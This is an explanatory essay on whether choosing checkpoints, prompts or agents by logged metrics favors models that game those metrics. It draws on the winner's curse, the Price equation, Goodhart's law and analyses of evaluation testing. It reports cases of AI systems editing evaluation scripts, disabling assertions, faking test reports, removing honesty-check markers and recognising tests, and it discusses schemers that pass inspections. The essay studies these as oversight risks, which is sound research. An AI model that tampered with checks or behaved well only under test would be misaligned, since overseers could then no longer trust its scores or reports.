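# Does choosing checkpoints by logged metrics favor models that game the metrics?

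## How models are chosen from logged metrics, and how a metric can be gamed

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, over many small steps. The training program periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Checkpoint selection is the step at which a developer decides which checkpoint to keep. The last one is not always the best, so developers score them and usually keep the one with the highest score. The score only approximates what the developer wants. A checkpoint can score highest because it is good, because it was lucky, or because it does well on the measure for reasons unrelated to quality. Whether choosing by score favors the third kind is an open question.

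### One choice from start to finish

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a general language model on school mathematics, which means continuing its training on examples of that one task. The run saves twenty checkpoints. The developer has also set aside a selection set of 300 problems that the model never trains on. A script tests each checkpoint on all 300 problems, checks the answers against a key and logs the percentage correct. These twenty percentages are the logged metrics. Someone then keeps the checkpoint with the highest percentage and deletes the other nineteen.

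Software often chooses checkpoints automatically, without anyone reading the log. Hugging Face's *Trainer features*, a documentation page for a popular training library, describes one setting that saves a new checkpoint only when the tracked metric improves and another that loads the best weights when training ends.

The numbers in the example are typical. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) examined 75 runs that each saved 10, 11 or 31 checkpoints, with a little over 300 examples available for choosing among them. In the median run, the best checkpoint scored 3.5 percentage points above the worst. *TrialJev* (2026), a paper on matching patients to clinical trials, used a far smaller selection set of 15 patients. In one of its runs, the loss (a measure of error; lower is better) fluctuated between 0.54 and 1.04 across checkpoints,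 and the paper calls the minimum "a noisy choice of checkpoint".

People also override logged metrics when choosing a checkpoint. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a language model built primarily for Tamil, describes a selection rule written in advance, with conditions on translation, tool use and safety probes. No checkpoint met the rule. The team waived one condition, and the first author picked the release checkpoint after a manual check with mixed results.

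Developers also use logged metrics to choose hyperparameters, the settings they fix before a run starts, such as the size of each training step. They choose the same way among runs that differ only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the data. A candidate is any checkpoint, hyperparameter setting or run that they compare in this way.

Prompts can be candidates too. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studies programs in which a language model reads its current instruction and four of its failures, then writes four new versions of the instruction. The program scores the new versions on a small set of items (16 to 256 in the main study) and keeps the best one if it beats the current version.

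At the end of development, the candidates are finished models awaiting release. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks models by the votes of users who compare two anonymous answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test many variants privately and publish only one variant's score. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the weeks before its Llama 4 release.

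### The parts of a score

It helps to split a recorded score into three parts:

M = Q + G + E

M is the logged score. Q is true quality, meaning how good the candidate is at what the developer wants, expressed on the same scale as M. G is gaming, the part of the score that recurs on every run of the same metric but does not reflect quality. E is luck, which depends on which items or random seeds came up and averages to zero over many draws. Inflation is M − Q, which equals G + E.

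Suppose a candidate's true quality is 70, a weakness in the grader adds 5 points, and a favorable set of items adds another 3, so the logged score is 78. If the developer runs the same metric on fresh items, the true quality is still 70 and the grader's weakness still adds 5, but the 3 points of luck are replaced by a new random error, which may be positive or negative. Over many reruns the score averages 75, and adding more fresh items won't bring it down to 70. To detect the remaining 5 points, the developer needs a trusted metric, which is an independent measure of quality that the candidates could not influence and that played no part in the choice. Careful grading by human experts might work.

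Hu and Tang also use the word "inflation", to mean the score on the selection set minus accuracy on 600 held-out items. Both numbers come from the same metric, so the subtraction removes Q and G and leaves only E. Their tasks have answer keys, which probably keeps G small, but this measurement could not detect gaming if it occurred.

If G is the same for every candidate, it doesn't affect which one is chosen. For example, if a lenient grader gives every candidate 5 extra points, all the scores are too high but the ranking is still right. G can distort the ranking when some candidates get more extra points than others.

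### Four sources of inflation

The simplest source of an inflated score is a lucky set of test items. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, Aya-Vision-8B, to Chatbot Arena. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models scored between them. The margin of error on each score was about 20 points, so chance could explain the 17-point gap. A company that published only the better score would have ranked four places higher with the same model.

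A second source of gaming is a flaw in the grader. Many metrics now use a language model, called an LLM judge, to grade answers. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarize 200 news articles and asked four judges to compare the summaries in pairs. The longer summary won about 74% of the pairs in which a judge picked a winner. When the researchers held every summary to a tenth of its article's length, the figure fell to about 57%. Some of the original preference for longer summaries may be legitimate, since they can include more of the article.

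*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) removed most of that ambiguity by using pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, so that a fair judge should call a tie. It measured bias as the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter. This was +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, close to zero for GPT-4o, and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. Formatting had a larger effect. Four of the five judges strongly favored answers in markdown (headings, bullet points and so on) over plain prose with the same content. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose markdown 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time. Newer judges may have different preferences, but G still depends on the grader as well as the candidate, so wordiness can raise a checkpoint's score with one judge and lower it with another.

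Third, a model may recognize a test and behave differently in it. Benchmark questions tend to share a tidy, recognizable layout. If a checkpoint has learned to associate that layout with cautious answers, it will look more cautious in a safety evaluation than it is with customers. New questions of the same kind have the same layout, so the difference appears on them too and counts as G.

The fourth source is tampering, in which the model changes the scoring code, the data or the recorded number. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) asked AI agents to improve a machine-learning model in a folder that also contained the evaluation script. An agent could train a better model or edit the script to print a better number. The researchers detected such edits by recomputing the metric with an untouched copy of the code. They recorded attempts in about half of the episodes in which agents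 were given only ordinary instructions to improve the metric.

Tampering is the only one of the four that requires access to files. A checkpoint that only answers questions cannot reach the log, but an agent that trains and scores candidates for a developer often can. Luck and grader flaws require nothing of the model. For example, a model that learned to write long answers from long training examples has a positive G under a judge that favors length, even though it has no aim concerning the judge. Recognizing a test requires something in the model to respond to the difference between tests and ordinary use, but this can be a learned association without any plan to deceive.

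Evaluators at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also leave the model's intent out of their definition. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator has built it, in a way that undermines the measurement. NIST, which houses the center, explains that a model cheats when it violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model intended. This seems the right approach for choosing among candidates, because an inflated score helps a candidate get chosen whether or not the model meant to inflate it.

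Exploiting a grader can be hard to distinguish from tampering with it when the task is to edit code. In one case that CAISI describes, o4-mini had to fix a bug that made an assertion fail (an assertion is a line that stops the program when some condition does not hold). It commented out the assertion, which disabled it, and the tests passed. The assertion was part of the program that the model was supposed to repair, so this is a flaw in the grader, whose tests did not distinguish disabling the assertion from fixing the bug. Other models attempted tampering by editing the test files themselves, but this did not raise their scores because the scoring system restored the files before grading.

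Leaked answers are harder to classify in this scheme. CAISI found GPT-5 and o3 searching the web for solutions to security puzzles. If fresh puzzles also have their solutions online, the advantage from searching carries over to them and belongs to G. If only the puzzles in the selection set have leaked, few people would call the advantage luck, but it disappears on fresh puzzles as luck does.

### The winner's curse

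The highest of several scores tends to overstate a model's quality because luck helped it come out on top. Suppose ten models are equally good, each would get 70% of all possible items right, and each is tested on 100 yes-or-no items. Chance gives each model's score a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which is about 7 points here. The winner's recorded score will therefore be around 77%, but on new items it will average 70%, like the other nine.

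This upward bias in the score of a candidate chosen for its high score is called the winner's curse. It grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 2.6 points with two models to 8.6 with twenty, and it halves when the selection set is four times as large. These figures assume that the candidates' errors are independent, but checkpoints from one run, tested on the same items, tend to get the same ones wrong. An error that all of them share shifts their scores together and doesn't affect which one is chosen. If half of the variance from chance is shared, the winner's average lead over the pool in the ten-model example drops from 7 points to 5. Hu and Tang build their model of prompt selection around this split between shared and individual error.

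Models in a real pool also differ in true accuracy. If the ten models' true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 4.6 points, the same as the noise, and the errors are again independent, the model with the highest logged accuracy leads the pool average by about 10 points. About 5 of those points are a real difference and 5 are luck, so choosing that model still helps, but only by about half its logged lead.

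Keeping a change whenever it scores better produces the same bias, even with a single candidate. In an example from Hu and Tang, with rounded numbers, an edit to a prompt lowers its true score by 5 points, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 5 points. About one time in six, the error makes the edit look like an improvement, and the program accepts it. The error in those cases averages 7.6 points, so the log records an average gain of 2.6 points when the true score fell by 5.

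Statisticians knew of this effect long before language models. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed that choosing a model by optimizing a criterion over-fits that criterion, and that the effect is often as large as the performance differences between learning algorithms. Chang and colleagues found a similar effect among checkpoints. The best checkpoint lost nearly all of its lead over the final one when both were compared on items not used in the selection.

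No model in the ten-model example has any G. The winner's score is inflated, and the developer has still not selected for gaming.

### Selection and training

Selection picks from finished checkpoints without changing their weights, so if none of twenty checkpoints pads its answers, selection can't produce one that does. Training, by contrast, uses a score to change the weights. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, each answer receives a reward score, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Over many rounds, a habit that was rare at the start can become more common.

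Both processes appear in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account of a ChatGPT update that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. In training, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Before release, standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, though some expert testers thought its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update based on the users' response and began to withdraw it three days later. User approval therefore influenced both the training and the release decision. The sycophancy itself appears to have come from training. OpenAI published no figures for the candidates it rejected, so the case does not show whether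 the release decision favored a more sycophantic model than the alternatives.

Some procedures, such as early stopping, lie between the two. In early stopping, the program ends the run once the metric has failed to improve for a set number of rounds, so the metric determines which checkpoints exist as well as which one the developer keeps. In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) found that choosing directly by the target metric often did as well as choosing by validation loss, or better, when training ran to its planned end, but sometimes did worse when the metric also stopped the training. Early stopping still belongs with selection because it doesn't adjust the weights to raise the score.

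Hu and Tang's prompt loops are closer to training, although they change no weights either. Each winning instruction is the starting point for the next four, so the effects of many small choices can accumulate.

A developer may also use the same grader for training and for choosing checkpoints. *PragReST* (2026), a project on teaching models to understand implied meaning, generated new questions for choosing among its checkpoints and discarded any that had appeared in training. The same judge that had set the training reward scored the answers. New questions guard against memorized answers, but not against a quirk of the judge that the model has already learned to satisfy.

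### The question, stated exactly

Let c be the chosen candidate and Ḡ the average of G over the whole pool. The question is whether G(c) − Ḡ is positive on average over many repetitions of the same kind of choice.

Whether selection favors gaming is a narrower question than whether the winner's score is too high, which can happen through luck alone. It also differs from whether the winner is a bad model. Suppose luck plays no part, checkpoint A has a true quality of 70 and no gaming, and checkpoint B has a true quality of 68 and 5 points of gaming. B wins by 73 to 70. Its gaming is above the pool average of 2.5, and the developer loses 2 points of quality by choosing it over A. If A's quality were 75 instead, A would win, and the chosen checkpoint would have less gaming than the pool average. B's gaming is the same in both cases, but it exceeds the gap in quality only in the first.

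## The case that selection rewards gaming

Checkpoint B won in the last example because its 5 points of gaming outweighed its 2-point shortfall in quality. The same reasoning applies to a whole pool of candidates. A point of gaming raises the logged score as much as a point of quality, and the developer sees only the total. Picking the highest total therefore partly selects for gaming, unless the candidates that game most are so much worse in quality that they lose anyway.

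### How a choice changes traits that nobody chose

By the Robertson–Price identity, a result from evolutionary biology, selection changes the average of a trait by the covariance between that trait and relative fitness, w. An individual's relative fitness is its success in leaving descendants divided by the population's average. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. *Dynamical BLUP modeling of reaction norm evolution* notes that the trait can be anything with a numerical value, biological or not.

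So the trait can be gaming. When a developer keeps one of N candidates, w is N for that candidate and 0 for the rest, which averages to 1. The identity then becomes

G(c) − Ḡ = Cov(w, G)

The left side is how much more the winner games the metrics than the pool does on average, and the question is whether this difference tends to be positive or negative. The full version of the identity, the Price equation, has a second term for differences between parents and their descendants. That term is zero here because a saved checkpoint doesn't change when the developer keeps it.

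In the simplest case, gaming is unrelated to both quality and luck. If one candidate's gaming goes up and everything else stays the same, its chance of having the highest score can rise but cannot fall. So over many repetitions, gaming and winning have a positive covariance, provided that gaming varies enough to sometimes change the winner. This holds even if the scores don't follow a bell curve.

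### The covariance formula

To find the size of the effect, and its direction when gaming and quality are related, we need the stronger assumption that Q, G and E are jointly normal and the N candidates are independent draws. Jointly normal means that each variable, and any weighted sum of them, follows a bell curve.

1. With jointly normal traits, average gaming rises or falls in a straight line with the score. Candidates that score one point above the mean have, on average, Cov(G, M)/Var(M) more gaming than the mean, where Var(M) is the variance of the score, the square of its standard deviation SD(M).
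2. The winner's score lies k × SD(M) above the mean on average, where k is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty.
3. Multiplying the two gives the winner's average excess gaming:

average of G(c) − Ḡ = k × Cov(G, M) / SD(M)

When candidates are ranked by one score, statisticians call a second trait that comes along with it a concomitant. *Concomitants of Order Statistics from Morgenstern Family* (Scaria, 2003) traces the theory to a 1973 paper by David that used the same straight-line model. In one of Scaria's examples, a breeder picks rams on their genetic make-up, and the concomitant is the wool quality of a daughter. *Concomitants of Multivariate Order Statistics With Application to Judgment Poststratification* (Wang, Stokes and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of an employer who ranks applicants on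 a screening test and wants to know how well the top scorer will do the job. The concomitant is desirable in both examples, but the same formula applies to an unwanted trait.

The breeder's equation, which *The 'algebra of evolution'* explains in a study of body mass in wild birds, predicts how much a selected trait will change in the next generation. It multiplies the selection differential (how far the chosen parents exceed the average) by heritability (how much of that difference the next generation keeps). An animal that grew large because of good pasture doesn't pass the extra size on to its offspring. Similarly, a checkpoint doesn't keep the luck that raised its logged score, but it does keep any tendency to game the metric.

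The equation assumes that the selected trait itself causes the difference in fitness. That is doubtful in nature, but more plausible when a breeder chooses parents by measuring the trait. It is more plausible still when software reads one number from a log and deletes every checkpoint except the one with the highest value. The assumption fits less well when people override the metric, as the Agaram team did.

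With several traits, selection on one also changes any trait correlated with it. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection*, a study of the plant *Brassica rapa*, divides each trait's response into a direct part, from the trait's own variation, and an indirect part, from its covariance with other selected traits. The same division works for gaming. If luck is independent of quality and gaming,

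Cov(G, M) = Var(G) + Cov(G, Q)

The direct part, Var(G), is positive whenever candidates differ in gaming. The indirect part, Cov(G, Q), is negative if the candidates that game more tend to be worse.

### When selection works against gaming

The sum is negative only if the correlation between gaming and quality is below −SD(G)/SD(Q). This means that each extra point of gaming must go with a loss of more than one point of quality, on average across the pool. Otherwise, candidates that game more also tend to score higher.

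If gaming varies as much as quality does, no negative correlation between the two is strong enough to make selection favor models that game less. If gaming varies half as much, the correlation must be below −0.5, so gaming would have to be markedly more common in worse models. If it varies a tenth as much, a correlation below −0.1 is enough. The presumption that selection favors gaming is therefore weak when candidates hardly differ in gaming, although the effect in either direction is then small.

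Luck does not appear in the condition. It increases SD(M), which weakens selection for gaming and for quality in the same proportion. A developer who enlarges the selection set reduces the luck in the scores, so the choice favors better models more strongly, but it also favors gaming more strongly if it favored gaming before.

Luck may not be fully independent of gaming. A candidate that searches the web for solutions, as some models did in CAISI's tests, gets a lucky boost to its score if the selection set has more leaked puzzles than usual. The covariance between gaming and luck is then positive, so selection favors gaming more than the condition implies.

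Selecting for gaming usually doesn't select against quality. The winner's average excess quality follows the same formula, with Cov(Q, M) = Var(Q) + Cov(G, Q), so the highest scorer can both game more and be better than the average candidate. Under a normal distribution, choosing by score lowers quality only if the correlation between gaming and quality is below −SD(Q)/SD(G), which is possible only when gaming varies more than quality. If the standard deviation of gaming is twice that of quality, the correlation must be below −0.5. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that under other distributions, if extreme errors are common enough, the metric and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

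When the same judge sets the training reward and chooses the checkpoint, as in PragReST, there is reason to expect selection to favor gaming among checkpoints from one run. These checkpoints are not independent draws, since training pushes the judge's scores up. If the model also increasingly satisfies the judge's quirks, gaming rises along with the scores, and the highest-scoring checkpoints will tend to game the most. This holds even if true quality has started to fall, as long as the judge's scores are still rising. This conclusion is a deduction rather than a measurement, and it does not cover runs in which the judge's quirks play no part.

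### Which kind of Goodhart's law this is

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less reliable once people optimize for it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into four kinds, two of which apply directly to choosing among candidates.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when someone selects on an imperfect measure and so also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal. Here that difference is called inflation, and it includes both luck and gaming. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, the difference is random noise, so the result is the winner's curse. They also describe a measure that depends on another factor unrelated to the goal. A judge's preference for long answers is one such factor. Selection then favors that factor too, which they class as a worsened form of regressional Goodhart. The covariance formula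 describes this form.

Causal Goodhart requires an intervention, such as a teacher raising students' grades without teaching them anything. Choosing among finished checkpoints changes neither the checkpoints nor how their scores arise, so it cannot produce causal Goodhart by itself. Tampering combines intervention with selection. A candidate first alters its own score, and the developer then picks the highest score, giving an altered score the same advantage as an equally high earned one.

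Writers differ on how to distinguish causal from regressional Goodhart. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) treats causal Goodhart as a generalization of regressional Goodhart. Its example is a grader that has learned to reward length because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting by that grader yields longer answers that are no more informative. Manheim and Garrabrant would not call this causal, since nobody intervened, but their account also predicts the longer answers.

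They use a separate category, adversarial Goodhart, for agents that pursue their own goals knowing which metric the regulator will use. A candidate of this kind games the metric on purpose, rather than just happening to have that trait.

### Patterns that cause their own selection

Mallen's December 2025 essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives a general account of how such traits could arise and persist. Mallen defines a cognitive pattern as any computation within an AI that affects its actions, such as a goal or a narrow habit like closing every bracket in a piece of code. A pattern gains influence when it comes to determine more of what the AI does. Mallen's central claim is that we should expect AIs to have the patterns whose behavior increases their own influence.

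To apply the model, one draws a causal diagram that ends with the pattern having influence once the AI is deployed. One then works out which actions the pattern would lead to and follows the arrows to see how much those actions contribute to that influence. Mallen's main example is a coding agent whose training reward is the number of test cases it passes plus a rating from another AI model. Some of the test cases are wrong, so an agent that tries to pass only the correct ones gets less reward than one that passes the wrong ones too and also aims for a high rating. The motivation that the developers intended is therefore not the one that the process favors most.

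Mallen uses the example of a log file to show that a high score alone doesn't guarantee that a pattern will persist. In each training episode, the program computes a reward, uses it to adjust the weights, and stores a number in a log. Suppose a pattern leads the agent to maximize the logged number. If the agent edits the log, the program still adjusts the weights using the original reward, so the edit does nothing to strengthen the pattern. Passing more tests does strengthen it, because the reward rises along with the logged number. An agent that cannot write to the log has to pass tests to raise the number, so training may strengthen a desire for high logged numbers more when the agent has no access to the log.

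The result changes when a developer uses the log to choose a checkpoint. Mallen notes that the diagram can include other selection pressures. Suppose two checkpoints both earned an average reward of 0.6, but one changed its logged figure to 0.9. Training favored neither, because the log did not affect it. The developer then keeps the one that edited its log, because its logged figure is higher. The diagram now has an arrow from the log to deployment, so editing the log helps the pattern survive.

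This advantage depends on three conditions. The edit must raise the checkpoint's number relative to the others. The model must also already tend to edit the log before the developer chooses a checkpoint. Training didn't reward editing the log, so this tendency would have to come from somewhere else, perhaps from tasks where tampering was rewarded. Finally, the developer must trust the log, because recomputing the two rewards would show that both were 0.6.

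### Tests before deployment

Testing a trained model before deciding whether to deploy it can work against gaming that training favored. Developers may use evaluations that played no part in training, examine the model's internal workings, or simply try it out. Mallen argues that the behavior that earns misaligned patterns the most reward in training is often behavior that these tests would expose. For example, developers can credibly offer the model a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A model that seeks only reward will accept, even if it knows that the developers will then try to remove the tendency.

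The same tests may favor a more dangerous kind of model. A model that wants to be deployed, either as an end in itself or to gain power later, has a reason to refuse the offer and behave well. Mallen thinks such models are notably less likely to fail inspection, though they may still fail if they cannot tell which situations are tests. He concludes that repeated testing ideally selects for the motivations developers intended, but risks selecting for competent schemers (models that behave well to gain power later) if developers cannot reliably identify them. In terms of the score, an inspection is one more metric with its own G. It removes candidates whose gaming it detects but may leave others whose gaming it misses.

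Developers who try again after each failure may also start training on material that closely resembles their evaluations. The model can then learn to behave well specifically in evaluations, or to recognize them. Mallen thinks this happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In a later clarification, Mallen keeps the basic model but says that it leaves out important influences on an AI's motivations. The main one is reflection, the AI's own deliberation about what it wants, which he says might be the dominant cause. He also expects ideas that AIs pass on to one another to matter more as AIs become able to work coherently for longer. He stresses that very different motives can produce the same behavior in training, including gaming the reward wherever possible. Choosing checkpoints by score can therefore favor a model that games without showing developers why it does so. Some gaming models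 might behave much as they did in training, while others might seek power once deployed.

Mallen's argument is conceptual, and he does not estimate how strong these pressures are. He also cautions that selection is only one of several influences. Many current models probably never learned some tricks that would have earned them more reward, because they never happened to try those tricks during training.

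### Programs that evolved under a score

Researchers who evolve programs have selected them by score for decades. Their software makes many variants of a program, scores them, and produces more new variants from those with higher scores. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 32 accounts of surprising results from this field in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They chose the accounts from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so the accounts show what can happen but not how often.

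In one account, digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, evolved to behave differently during a test. Charles Ofria was studying how they cope with harmful mutations and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system measured each mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment and removed any mutant that copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a time and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves whenever they received those inputs, so they passed the test even though they copied faster everywhere else.

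Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the ordinary environment, but copying rates still went up. Organisms now sometimes skipped the tasks that sped up their copying. One that skipped them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and the survivors could then outpace their neighbors. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that copied faster than its ancestors.

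Selection clearly produced the evasion here, since the mutations were random and nothing in the system was trying to evade the test. The parallel with checkpoints is only partial, though. Slow organisms passed the test too, and the evasive ones took over because they also left more offspring outside it, generation after generation. A checkpoint that behaves well only in tests has no such advantage outside them. It is chosen once, and its test behavior helps it only if other checkpoints do worse on the test.

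GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by evolving them, is closer to choosing by a logged metric because it favors variants that pass more tests. Researchers gave it a broken sorting program whose tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a variant that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. This variant cannot sort, but it scores higher than a genuine repair that still fails one test.

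In another GenProg experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched reference files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, though they were plainly broken. One variant had deleted the reference files, which caused the scoring function to give full marks to that variant and all its peers. This is tampering, but it shows little selection for tampering, because the variant that deleted the files had no advantage once every program in the pool had a perfect score.

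Lehman and colleagues observe that exploiting a loophole is often simpler for evolution than doing the intended task. If that is also true of trained models, some checkpoints may game the metric before any have learned much of the intended skill.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that more closely resembles current AI development. Each candidate is a coding agent, made up of a language model whose weights never change and a program that controls it. An agent reads the logs of its own evaluation, proposes an improvement and rewrites its program, which creates a new candidate. The system keeps every new agent that can still edit code. Agents with higher scores and fewer offspring are more likely to be chosen as parents.

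The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tended to fake tool use when its context became very long. In one case it wrote a test report showing that every test had passed, though it had run none. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the developers' own account, adds that an agent later took such a report as evidence that its changes worked. The team assigned the system to solve this problem. The agent's program recorded a special marker whenever it actually used a tool, and a hidden function checked whether the model had copied those markers into its ordinary text, which would mean that it was faking. The maximum score was 2.

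Over 150 rounds, one agent reached a score of 1.67 by honest means, which included removing fake tool use from the model's output. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had stopped recording the markers that the checking function looked for, despite instructions not to change them, so the function found nothing and the model could go on faking tool use. The team discovered this because it had a record of every code change. A developer who looked only at the scores would have kept the agent that disabled the check.

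In this case, choosing by score favored gaming, since the highest-scoring agent gamed the metric and the next-best did not. But the case doesn't show that selection created the gaming. A language model proposed the change after reading evaluation logs, so the variant was not a random mutation that selection preserved. It also took only two steps to reach, which left little time for selection to shape it. Sakana AI reports that agents removed the markers in "some cases" but gives no rate, so Cov(G, M) can't be estimated from this case.

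The main experiment, in which the same system tried to improve its general coding ability, is evidence that choosing by score can also find agents that are really better. The best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark not used in its development, it scored 28.9%, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. An agent that evolved on Polyglot gained less when tested on SWE-bench, reaching 24.5%. Tricks specific to one benchmark would not have carried over to the other, so a good part of the improvement was probably real, though some of it could have come from tricks that work on coding benchmarks in general.

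Zhang and colleagues also found that agents gamed the score for faked tool use more often when they could see the checking functions while rewriting their own code.

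## The case that choosing a model is much weaker than training it

Choosing models by a metric may favor those that game it and still do little harm compared with training on that metric. Selection can only pick among behaviors the candidates already have, and a developer usually has only dozens of candidates. On this view, a developer with a useful but imperfect test should keep it out of training and use it only to choose among finished models.

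### Discarding models that fail a test

Matt MacDermott made this argument in March 2025. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 essay on which tests belong in training, restates it. CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

MacDermott imagines a developer with a list of ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one with the aims its developers intended. 10% of the ideas work. The developer has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. For any misaligned model that fails, a small change to its weights would be enough to make it pass while staying misaligned.

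Suppose the developer changes the training objective to penalize failing the test. MacDermott expects the misaligned models to change just enough to pass. The developer then learns nothing from a pass, and about 10% of the models are aligned, as before. He offers this as an intuition, since the result depends on the path training takes through the possible weights.

Now suppose the developer trains without the test, applies it once at the end, throws away any model that fails and starts again with another idea. Out of 100 models, 10 are aligned and 9 of those pass, while 90 are misaligned and 9 of those also pass. The first model to pass therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned. By Bayes' rule, the odds of alignment after a pass equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often aligned models pass than misaligned ones. Here the odds start at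 1 to 9 and the ratio is 9, so the odds become even. Throwing one model away doesn't alter the next, so the test stays equally accurate.

In MacDermott's illustration, two people each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Alice asks strangers to translate a sentence, and the first person who can do it speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing both the prize and the sentence, and the first person to walk past looks up the translation, whether or not they speak French.

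In MacDermott's example, 9 of the 100 models are misaligned but pass the test, and they make up half of the 18 that pass. Discarding the models that fail therefore raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 50%, but it also raises the share that are misaligned and pass from 9% to 50%. If those 9 would pass again on fresh questions, they are gaming the test, and selection has favored gaming. Training against the test would be worse, since about 90% of the models would then be misaligned and pass. The example supports the claim that selection is safer than training, but not the claim that selection is neutral.

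The benefit shrinks quickly when the test is weaker or fewer candidates are aligned. MacDermott concedes that if 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned. More independent tests would help, because their likelihood ratios multiply. Passing two tests as good as the one in his main example would raise a model's chance of being aligned from 10% to 90%, provided that misaligned models that pass the first are no more likely than other misaligned models to pass the second.

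That condition is hard to meet. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* points out that keeping a test out of training is a matter of degree, since the test may fail in the same cases as the tests used in training. A checkpoint that has learned to satisfy one LLM judge may also satisfy another judge with the same quirks. The second judge's likelihood ratio then falls toward 1, even though that judge wasn't used in training.

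### Tests that honest models fail

By Bayes' rule, selecting the models that pass a test raises the share of honest ones only if honest models pass more often than gaming ones. Suppose a coding benchmark contains some wrong test cases, like the ones in Mallen's example, and 5% of candidates do whatever gets past the tests. These candidates pass 90% of the time and honest candidates pass 30% of the time. Out of 1,000 candidates, 45 of the 50 that game will pass, along with 285 of the 950 honest ones. Gaming candidates then make up about 14% of those that pass, nearly three times their share of the original pool. A developer who follows MacDermott's procedure exactly is therefore more likely to choose a gaming model than one who picks at random from all the candidates.

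A published reply to MacDermott calls a test "worse than useless" when misaligned models pass it more often than aligned ones. In the reply's example, this could happen if a developer rewarded models for confessing few mistakes, because a mostly aligned model will have some small mistakes to confess, while a misaligned one can never admit any.

### Related ideas and limited retries

MacDermott's calculation gives each training idea an independent 10% chance of success. But according to the reply, the ideas tend to succeed or fail together, because they come from people who talk to one another and many runs differ only in a few hyperparameters.

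A small change to his example shows how much this matters. Suppose it is equally likely that 20% of the ideas work or that none do, so the average is still 10%. If none work, the developer keeps discarding models until a misaligned one passes. Across both possibilities, the first model to pass is aligned about 35% of the time, instead of 50%. The chance that it is aligned falls from 50% if it passes on the first attempt to 21% if it passes after nine failures, because nine failures in a row suggest that none of the ideas work.

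Retries also cost money. In the original example only 18% of models pass, so the developer trains five or six on average. In the reply's scenario, an organization might throw away several $10 billion training runs before abandoning the approach. If the developer can afford three runs and releases the third whatever its result, the chance of releasing an aligned model is 23%. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* adds that success on the next try depends on how far back the developer restarts the run and how much the failed test revealed about what went wrong.

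Choosing among checkpoints requires no extra training runs, since one finished run may have saved twenty of them. But they all come from the same training approach, so if it was bad, all twenty may be bad in the same way.

The reply's main objection is to the assumption that training against a test leaves the share of aligned models at 10%. Training on a test may make the test less informative but also make more models aligned, and a developer should care about the net result. In MacDermott's example, training would do as well as selection if it raised the share of aligned models to 50%, even if every model then passed. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that training with a lie detector could produce either honest or evasive models, depending on the detector's accuracy, how much the models explored and how strongly a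 penalty kept them close to the original model. The share of aligned models could therefore stay at 10%, but a developer shouldn't assume that it will.

### A limit on how often the winner games

One limit on selection holds for any metric. Suppose a share p of candidates game and the developer keeps one out of N. The winner can game only if at least one candidate does. If the candidates are independent, the chance that all N are honest is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that the winner games is at most

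1 − (1 − p)^N, which is never more than Np

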